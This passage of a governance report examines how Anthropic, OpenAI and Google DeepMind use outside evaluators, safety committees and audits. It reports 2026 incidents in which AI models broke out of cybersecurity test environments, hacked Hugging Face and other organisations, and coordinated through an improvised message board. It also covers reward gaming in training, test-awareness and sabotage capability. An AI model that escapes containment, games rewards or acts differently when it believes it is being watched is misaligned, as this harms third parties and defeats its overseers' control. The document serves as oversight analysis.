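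Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not, and it made no redactions. Still, a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic had the same power over a review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. At Larkfield, the invented company, a reviewer with only that access would have read the head of training's report and never learned of the second hacking trial.

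### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has since given METR more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators.

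METR had already begun a more thorough study in August. Over 11 weeks it examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

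Whether the true speedup is above or below two matters for governance. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the Risk Report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

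Under the RSP, a model can also count as highly capable if the pace of progress doubles and automation plausibly explains the change. Anthropic estimates the pace itself, so a small difference in its estimate around that threshold can determine whether outside review is voluntary or compulsory. Nothing was lost this time, because METR was reviewing the report anyway, but a rule that required outside review of every Risk Report would not depend on such a fine judgment.

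Readers cannot check most of METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern when the subject is speeding up AI research. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An outsider's assessment is more credible than the company's own, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts cannot tell whether METR chose the right one.

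### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced pilot projects with four organizations:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice.
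- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers intended.
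- Goodfire, a company that analyzes the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

The projects are a response to a limitation of earlier outside testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, when the company might already have used it internally for months. Tests of the final version also reveal little about the company's own monitoring, which affects the risk as much as the model does.

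#### Access to models and staff

According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the assessors can receive source code, training data, monitoring records and intermediate versions of models, as each project requires. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller, six-week project starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce writes that this is not comparable to employee-level access. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

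Assessors' access to staff is the most disputed point. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has a list of approved contacts. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches its team, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Under this rule, Larkfield's tester could not have told an assessor about the missing result without her employer learning of the contact. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

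#### Publication and disputes

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

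Transluce may not publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public knows least about these models, and Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks may arise from them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if assessors find that a model is unready, the public could end up reading the criticism only after the launch.

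The best part of Transluce's agreement is that it lets Transluce reach OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Transluce first raises a dispute about access or redactions with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the SSC, or to the SSC directly if that is not enough. The SSC will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Because management cannot edit them, the committee could learn of a weak test it would otherwise never hear about.

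#### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for conflicts of interest, security problems and confidentiality problems. Its protocols for embedded assessments also cover disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period generally requires people to wait before moving between a reviewer and the company under review, so that nobody assesses a former team or a future employer.

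Conflicts of interest can involve whole organizations too. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the reported offer makes its relationship with OpenAI, its client, unusual. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the pilot overall and considers all four organizations good choices, but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

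Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026) sharply criticizes the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He objects that its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing evaluators, because an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back.

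The last objection is the hardest to answer because it applies even to an evaluator who takes no money. But METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and received much closer access five months later. One case does not show that evaluators can criticize a company without risking their access, but it is evidence against the idea that evaluators who depend on access can only praise the companies they evaluate.

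### Google DeepMind's outside testers

Google has given outsiders access in a less formal way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Google and three other companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved the non-public information it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than tied to product launches, so it can cover unreleased models.

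Apollo Research also assessed Gemini 4 Argon, with results dated 13 October 2026. The model misbehaved much less often than its predecessors. But its output also contained more mentions of possibly being in a test, which made Apollo less sure that it would behave as well in normal use. The model scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, and higher than people had, so Apollo was less confident about the upper limit of its abilities.

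A launch committee should hear doubts like these. Google does not appear to have disclosed whether its Launch Review forum discussed them. It also does not appear to have announced embedded assessors like those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Can outside reviewers change a decision?

The companies choose or approve their reviewers, and only Anthropic's RSP gives a body outside management a say in the choice. None of the published terms lets a reviewer delay a model.

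| Review | Who chooses the reviewers | Company's control over publication | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review under Anthropic's RSP | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Reviewers must protect confidential information | Comments due 30 days after reviewers receive the report, usually after executives have approved it |
| METR on Anthropic's February report | Agreed between Anthropic and METR | Anthropic could veto or redact the review | Published nine weeks after METR began |
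| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm most information from staff | Two reports from a four-month project |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | One report from a six-week project |
| METR on Google and three other companies | Agreed between METR and each company | Companies approved the release of non-public information | Covered February and March 2026 |

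Money appears to be a smaller problem than one might expect, but an unpaid reviewer can still depend on the company for time and information. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR (2026) had an unpaid agreement with Anthropic to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR had ten business days to run its own tests, and Anthropic supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

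By the standards of the 2011 bank guidance, these reviewers are competent, and their incentives are better than those of employees with stock, but their influence is limited. METR's criticism has changed what Anthropic wrote, but there appears to be no public case of an outside reviewer changing, delaying or stopping a release at any of the three companies. Their informed criticism is therefore only part of effective challenge (test 5).

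OpenAI could supply the missing part by giving the SSC every assessor's findings before the SSC considers a launch. Anthropic could do much the same by sending METR's comments to its board's safety and risk committee before the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Both companies' directors would keep the decision, and the reviewers would not need a veto.

### What outside scores measure

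Outside organizations also grade the companies. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so on many criteria none of the twelve policies was strong.

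The study's criteria fall under four headings: identifying, analyzing, treating and governing risks. The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, oversight, culture and transparency. A policy scores higher if it names the people who own each risk, explains how the company decides whether to proceed, involves internal and external auditors, and gives a board committee oversight of risk. These criteria are close to several of the eight tests.

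SaferAI, a French nonprofit whose staff took part in the study, publishes ratings under the same four headings. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and rated all three weak. The study and the ratings share people and a method, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. OpenAI's rating still covers its current Preparedness Framework, but Anthropic and Google have both rewritten their policies since then.

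The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, uses a different method for its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts assigns letter grades based on public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The index's section on governance and accountability includes a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy, while a separate section covers safety frameworks. An overall grade is therefore weak evidence of who can challenge a release.

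Such scores show what a company has left out of its policy and make it harder to drop a commitment unnoticed, but they cannot show whether people follow the policy. Someone grading Anthropic from its documents in 2025 would have given it credit for its biological-weapons classifiers, which were off for millions of exchanges with contractors. Scores can also be too low. A grader who reads only the Frontier Safety Framework would give Google no credit for its Launch Review forum. OpenAI would get no credit for the two delays its safety committee formally requested, because they came to light in court testimony.

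## How the structures held up in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models in their cybersecurity tests had broken into other organizations' computers. These were internal tests, but the companies' policies deal mainly with releases. Their rules are less developed on who may start a dangerous test, who watches it and who can stop it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the limits of its models' ability to attack computer systems, so it ran them without the filters that block such attacks in its products. By 8 July, models that were supposed to stay in an isolated environment had reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and took private data and code. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that only a few employees used, and a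 smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network prompted an investigation, and a day later the company found evidence that its own models were involved. It said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI's staff had seen several warnings by then. In late May an internal team noticed models reaching the internet without permission, and one using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to models using such a board. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. On 5 July staff restoring a failed server noticed more unusual activity and opened a security incident.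 They brought a rebuilt server online the next day, and within two days models had reached the internet again.

#### Who approved the test

OpenAI does not appear to have said who approved the test, and its Preparedness Framework may not have required anyone to. The framework requires safeguards during development only for a model rated Critical. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyber offense but has apparently not published a rating for the research model. Unless OpenAI considered that model Critical, the framework did not require an executive to accept the risk of testing it, and a researcher may have started the test as a routine benchmark.

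Sending every benchmark to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would be impractical, because the group relies on test results to do its own work. But this test ran very capable models, deliberately without filters, on a task that called for attacks, so safety depended almost entirely on the isolation of the test environment. OpenAI could require someone outside the testing team to approve that isolation before such a test begins.

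#### Who was watching

A security monitoring system and on-call staff were responsible for watching the test. OpenAI also had a program for monitoring chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons about what to do next, but it was not running on the research model. The program focused on the work OpenAI considered riskiest, such as internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

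OpenAI now believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That may be true, but an earlier alert helps only if the person who receives it stops the test, and the staff on call on 27 June had an alert two weeks in advance.

OpenAI already had a response plan for safety incidents, and in May its Frontier Governance Framework described a procedure for rating an incident's severity and notifying the appropriate teams. After the attack, OpenAI promised to define which kinds of model behavior must be escalated to more senior people, and to "clarify decision rights" over pausing an activity, isolating systems and approving a restart. The promise to clarify these rights suggests that not everyone involved understood them in June.

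OpenAI has also made pausing the default. When a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, whereas they would now need a good reason to let it continue. This rule suits the problem better than requiring an executive's permission to pause, since the models work quickly and an alert may come in the middle of the night. An executive could still review each decision to continue, because a tired engineer may be too ready to call something a false alarm.

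#### Who was told

The employees who knew about the message board apparently did not tell the executives responsible for security, and OpenAI has not explained why. The employees may have thought it was a harmless curiosity. The Preparedness Framework lets staff report a violation or a concern about how the company carries it out, but an odd result in a research environment doesn't obviously count as either.

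Once OpenAI understood what had happened, its response teams reported regularly to executives. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that it was also briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on new restrictions and their impact, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) three days later that the committee was overseeing the company's review. On 28 July OpenAI promised to take the completed findings to the SSC and the SAG. The August report confirms that the investigation and repairs went through OpenAI's usual safety governance, but it describes only the two groups' general duties, not what either concluded.

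The independent review leaves the same gap. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) explains that OpenAI asked the AI safety research organizations METR and Redwood Research to study the models' behavior between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1,300 transcripts and arranged conversations with staff, which METR called an excellent precedent. The period suited a study of why the models attacked Hugging Face, but it began two days after the last of the three warnings, so the review could not show why people had not stopped the models earlier.

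Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that OpenAI's own report included almost none of its employees' reasoning. His criticism matters more for governance, because outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff made a reasonable decision on poor information or felt pressure to keep an important evaluation running. Better alerts would address the first problem, but the second would require a change in culture.

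### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, while the investigation was still under way. The team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed ways to contain them. According to the summary of the newspaper's account in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, biology and cybersecurity got separate owners, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

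An OpenAI spokesperson denied this on 18 August, saying that the company's research leaders for the main risk areas all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts agree that separate leaders handle separate subjects, and disagree only about whether those leaders and their staff still make up one team. This could matter because some dangers involve more than one subject. A cybersecurity specialist might look at the July test and see a model that was very good at hacking, while a specialist in loss of control would see one that ignored its limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood the attack "primarily as a security issue", and only later as a case of models resorting to improper strategies to solve hard tasks. What the team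 is called is unimportant if Jain brings the subjects together, but if nobody does, the reorganization made a known weakness worse.

The company's documents do not settle the question. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 lists the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems separately among the people who may propose changes to it. The previous December, SiliconANGLE (2025) described a job listing that placed the preparedness post within the Safety Systems organization and made it responsible for carrying out the Preparedness Framework, including threat models and capability tests. The written roles are therefore consistent with this work reporting to Jain.

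However, the spokesperson's quoted reply mentioned leaders for three subjects but no Head of Preparedness. The post may still exist, or it may have been vacant or abolished by August. If OpenAI had abolished it, the May document was out of date within three months, but the Preparedness Framework would not have needed correcting, because since 2025 it has not assigned the testing to a named team. OpenAI could resolve this by saying who holds the post and whether that person still compiles the evidence on all the risks for the SAG.

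### Astra and the August pause

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, says the company based this conclusion on several days of test results and on expert assessments. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

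On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. After the July incident it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

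#### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is supposed to halt development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI has often treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, so on a strict reading it should have stopped all work on Astra on 7 August. Instead, it continued some training and testing that met the new requirements, although a significant number of tasks were still paused on 18 August.

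A more lenient reading of the framework allows work to continue once the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced stricter controls on 7 August and paused whatever did not meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. The lenient reading is closer to the rule's purpose of preventing unprotected development, but it depends on the controls being good enough for a Critical model, and OpenAI has not said who judged that they were.

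The formal finding also never stopped anything, because OpenAI declared Astra Critical after it had already restarted the large run and decided that the model's safeguards were sufficient. The table compares what is publicly known about each decision with what the framework requires.

| Date (2026) | Decision | Who should decide under the framework | Who is on record as deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
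| 27 June | Let the cybersecurity test continue | Not specified | On-call staff |
| 7 August | Treat Astra as possibly Critical and pause some work | The SAG can determine whether a model has crossed a threshold; leadership decides what to do | "Us" |
| Disclosed 18 August | Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks and hold back the largest run | Leadership, presumably | "We" |
| 18 August | Rewrite the framework | Not clear from the public record | "We" |
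| 28 August | Restart the large run | Leadership, after the SAG has reviewed the safeguards, if OpenAI considered the model Critical | "We" |
| 1 September | Declare Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient | The SAG assesses both; leadership accepts the remaining risk | "We" |

OpenAI has attributed only one of these decisions to particular people. That decision turned out badly, and they were the most junior people involved. The chief executive or his designee presumably approved the others, but OpenAI says only that "we" made them. That makes it hard to check whether executives took responsibility for the risk decisions, as GOVERN 2.3 calls for.

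Research executives explained the decisions to the press. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Pachocki and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, briefed reporters on the August slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Glaese also presented the Critical finding. This doesn't show that they made the decisions, and research executives are well placed to describe what a model can do. Still, hearing from someone on the SAG or the SSC would have been more reassuring.

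The pause is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to slow down than anything in its policies. OpenAI delayed its most important model and accepted new monitoring that it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The two-week stop in training followed a public embarrassment, when almost any company would have done something. The decision on 7 August is more impressive because it followed from OpenAI's own tests. Somebody reported an unwelcome result, and the company changed its plans within days. This may have been effective challenge, or nobody in the company may have needed persuading.

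### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. It notified the organizations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs.

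Irregular, an outside testing company, built the test environment. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had noticed, nor had the two affected organizations that Anthropic initially reached.

As at OpenAI, nobody has publicly identified the person who approved the tests. The reasons the monitoring failed are clearer. In April Anthropic had started a company-wide effort to improve security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Each company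 may have assumed that the other had checked the connection. Anthropic now requires testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation and monitor the model in real time.

In August, before METR had started its outside review, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for it and found a set that its own July search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

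Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way and were reckless in pursuing their task. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, because the first explanation was more convenient for a company that sells these models.

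#### Where were the officer, the board and the trust?

In its July and August posts, Anthropic attributes the pauses, the new rules and the investigation to the company as a whole, and mentions no action by the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors and trustees may well have received briefings, and Jared Kaplan, who is both RSO and chief science officer, was very likely involved. But there is no public evidence of what any of them did.

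The reason may be that the Responsible Scaling Policy does not clearly cover this kind of event. A model that breaks into a company's database during a test may not count as a catastrophic risk, and a badly isolated test may not breach any specific commitment. If so, the RSO had no formal decision to make and the board was not due a report. The August Risk Report examined autonomous behavior, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz found it odd that the report left cyberattacks out of the main threats. The report covered events only up to 15 July, eight days before Anthropic began its search, so its approval is little evidence of how the chief executive and the RSO handled the incidents.

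That would be a serious gap. The same weakness in how a model is isolated could matter far more with a more capable model, and a near miss is the best time for directors to learn of it. Anthropic could require the RSO to report any unauthorized access by a model to the board and the trust, regardless of the damage.

In a letter dated 2 September, Rep. Casar told Dario Amodei that Anthropic's answers about the incidents were insufficient (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). He had asked how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized environment, and he wrote that the company had not addressed the question. Anthropic has been more forthcoming with METR. Their agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. These terms are considerably better than the one-week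 window at OpenAI, because METR can ask what people knew beforehand.

#### Stopping work before there was a scandal

Anthropic's August post also describes two earlier interventions that nobody outside the company was demanding. They may be the best public evidence that internal concerns affect development. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing new ones faster than the company could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

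The record is mixed. In some cases Anthropic's human reviewers dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake on 27 June. Both companies had automated detection systems but relied on staff who were probably busy and fairly junior to take the warnings seriously. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

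### No disclosed equivalent at Google

Google does not appear to have announced a comparable incident. Axios' August account of similar disclosures named Anthropic and Meta. Google's lack of an announcement is weak evidence that its tests were better isolated, because Anthropic did not know of its own incidents until it searched for them, and the first victims it contacted had not noticed them either. Google may have searched and found nothing, or may not have searched.

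Google DeepMind's governance therefore had no public test of this kind in 2026, and the company's silence should not count for or against it. The Frontier Safety Framework requires approval for some high-risk internal deployments but does not say whether a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards would count as one. Google could publish the results of a search like Anthropic's, including the number of test runs it examined.

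### Two resignations

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (2026), reported that he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the subject surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. He was giving his personal view, not a company reply.

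David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) quotes him calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

Coxon objected mainly to the direction of the whole industry, and someone could share that objection while believing that Anthropic's officer and trustees did their jobs properly. Robinson's job was much closer to the decisions at issue, because the person who writes up the evidence on a model can see which findings stay in after editing. But outsiders can't check a charge as broad as "broken" without details of a suppressed result or an ignored objection.

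OpenAI's reply is partly convincing. The August pause shows that the company sometimes slows down. But working controls don't guarantee a culture of acting on them, and on 27 June staff received a warning from one and let the test run. Robinson's complaint also came soon after three dismissed members of OpenAI's safety staff warned that former colleagues were afraid to speak up. All four may have had personal grievances, but similar complaints from people in different positions deserve more weight than any one complaint alone.

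It is harder to say how either company received dissent before the resignations. Neither man is known to have used a formal reporting channel, and there is no public record of a director hearing his concerns. Hubinger's case is encouraging for Anthropic, since he holds a senior post and has said publicly that the technology his employer builds may well be catastrophic. But a company that tolerates a general warning might still resist an employee who wanted to delay a particular model, because the delay would cost it more.

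### How the events affect the earlier findings

OpenAI's clear division of roles (test 1) holds for releases but only partly for internal tests. Its plan to clarify who may pause or restart an activity is good evidence that roles in internal tests are not fully clear. Anthropic already met test 1 only partly, and its incidents add another unclear boundary, between a developer and the outside company that runs its tests.

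The incidents also complicate the case for separating testers from developers (test 4). NIST's advice is meant to protect a test from people who want the model to pass. In July the danger came from the test itself, and a fully independent testing team might have been just as keen to finish it. Testers who run dangerous experiments therefore need independent oversight too. At Larkfield, the invented company, moving the five testers under the chief risk officer would protect their results, but it wouldn't ensure that anybody checked whether their practice networks were cut off from the internet.

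On effective challenge (test 5), both companies have now shown that they will interrupt valuable work, sometimes on the strength of their own evidence. This makes it less likely that their safety policies are merely for show. It doesn't show that an adviser can change the mind of an unwilling executive, because nobody has disclosed a disagreement. Several questions would have to be answered first:

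- Did the SAG recommend the August pause, or did leadership act without it?
- Did the SSC approve the restart of the large run on 28 August?
- Did Anthropic's RSO, directors or trustees ask for anything that management had not already planned?
- Did anyone at either company argue for stopping the tests before July, and if so, who overruled them?

OpenAI and Anthropic could answer most of these questions without revealing technical secrets, by stating which position or committee made each decision and whether anyone recommended a different decision.

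## Internal audit and the legal duty to assign responsibility

An internal auditor checks whether an organization's controls work and reports directly to its board. NIST's Playbook lists "AI audit functions" among the roles an organization should define under GOVERN 2.1, alongside the board and senior management. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to give internal auditors any task in their frontier safety policies. NIST does not require them to, but laws in California and the European Union now press developers to explain who is responsible for severe risks.

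### What internal auditors do

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, reserves the term "internal audit" for a team that evaluates how well a company manages risk, is independent of senior management, and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee (*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, 2023).

Testers find out what a model can do, and a chief risk officer tells the board how much danger that creates. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the risk officer's account. Directors need this help because most work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.

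Outside reviewers such as METR are more independent than any employee. But in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) points out that they may lack context, may not receive sensitive information, and usually assess a company at a single point in time. He therefore wants developers to have both outside reviewers and internal auditors.

At Larkfield, the invented company, an internal auditor could find two hacking trials in the test logs and ask why the head of training's report included only one. This would probably happen months after the launch, but the auditor would report the answer to the directors without going through the head of training.

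### The case for auditors and its limits

Schuett expects internal auditors to find controls that look good on paper but do not work. They could examine how a developer chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. The frameworks he studied all included commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate, which gave staff a reason to judge the safeguards adequate.

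Schuett also suggests that employees could take concerns to the auditors in confidence. If a research lead threatened to fire an engineer for objecting to a release, the engineer could go to the auditors, who are outside the lead's chain of command and could tell the directors. He acknowledges that this is not a typical task for auditors.

An audit might catch a fault like Anthropic's failure to apply its biological-weapons filters to contractors. An auditor could have compared a list of everyone using the models with a list of those whose traffic the filters screened, without knowing any biology.

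*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) calls this a system-level audit. It covers the access controls, monitoring and incident response around a model, and can borrow methods from ordinary security audits. Auditing a model's abilities is harder, because it requires scarce specialists and the results go out of date quickly. An audit of committees and decision rights is cheapest, but it can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies, but its staff left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

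Schuett concedes that auditors would slow releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks an audit that found flaws in that work could have added weeks or months. According to Gomez and colleagues, even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, while major models were coming out about every 110 days. Internal audit is therefore a poor way to approve individual launches and is better suited to checking the process between launches, so that the company does not repeat mistakes.

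Senior managers can also informally influence auditors who are independent on paper. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, so Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. Gomez and colleagues favor an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, and warn against having technical staff audit controls they recently helped design.

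There is little evidence that any of this reduces risk. In 2022 Schuett found no good studies of whether the three lines of defense work. Internal audit had somewhat more support. In a survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. But an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing risk. The argument for auditors at AI developers rests mostly on plausibility and on how easily they could have found faults like Anthropic's.

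### The three lines at an AI company

Schuett puts research and product managers, up to the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer, in the first line of defense. The risk management team and the legal and compliance department form the second line, and internal audit forms the third.

Jared Kaplan's two jobs at Anthropic put him in both the first and second lines, so he may have no peer whose main job is to challenge him.

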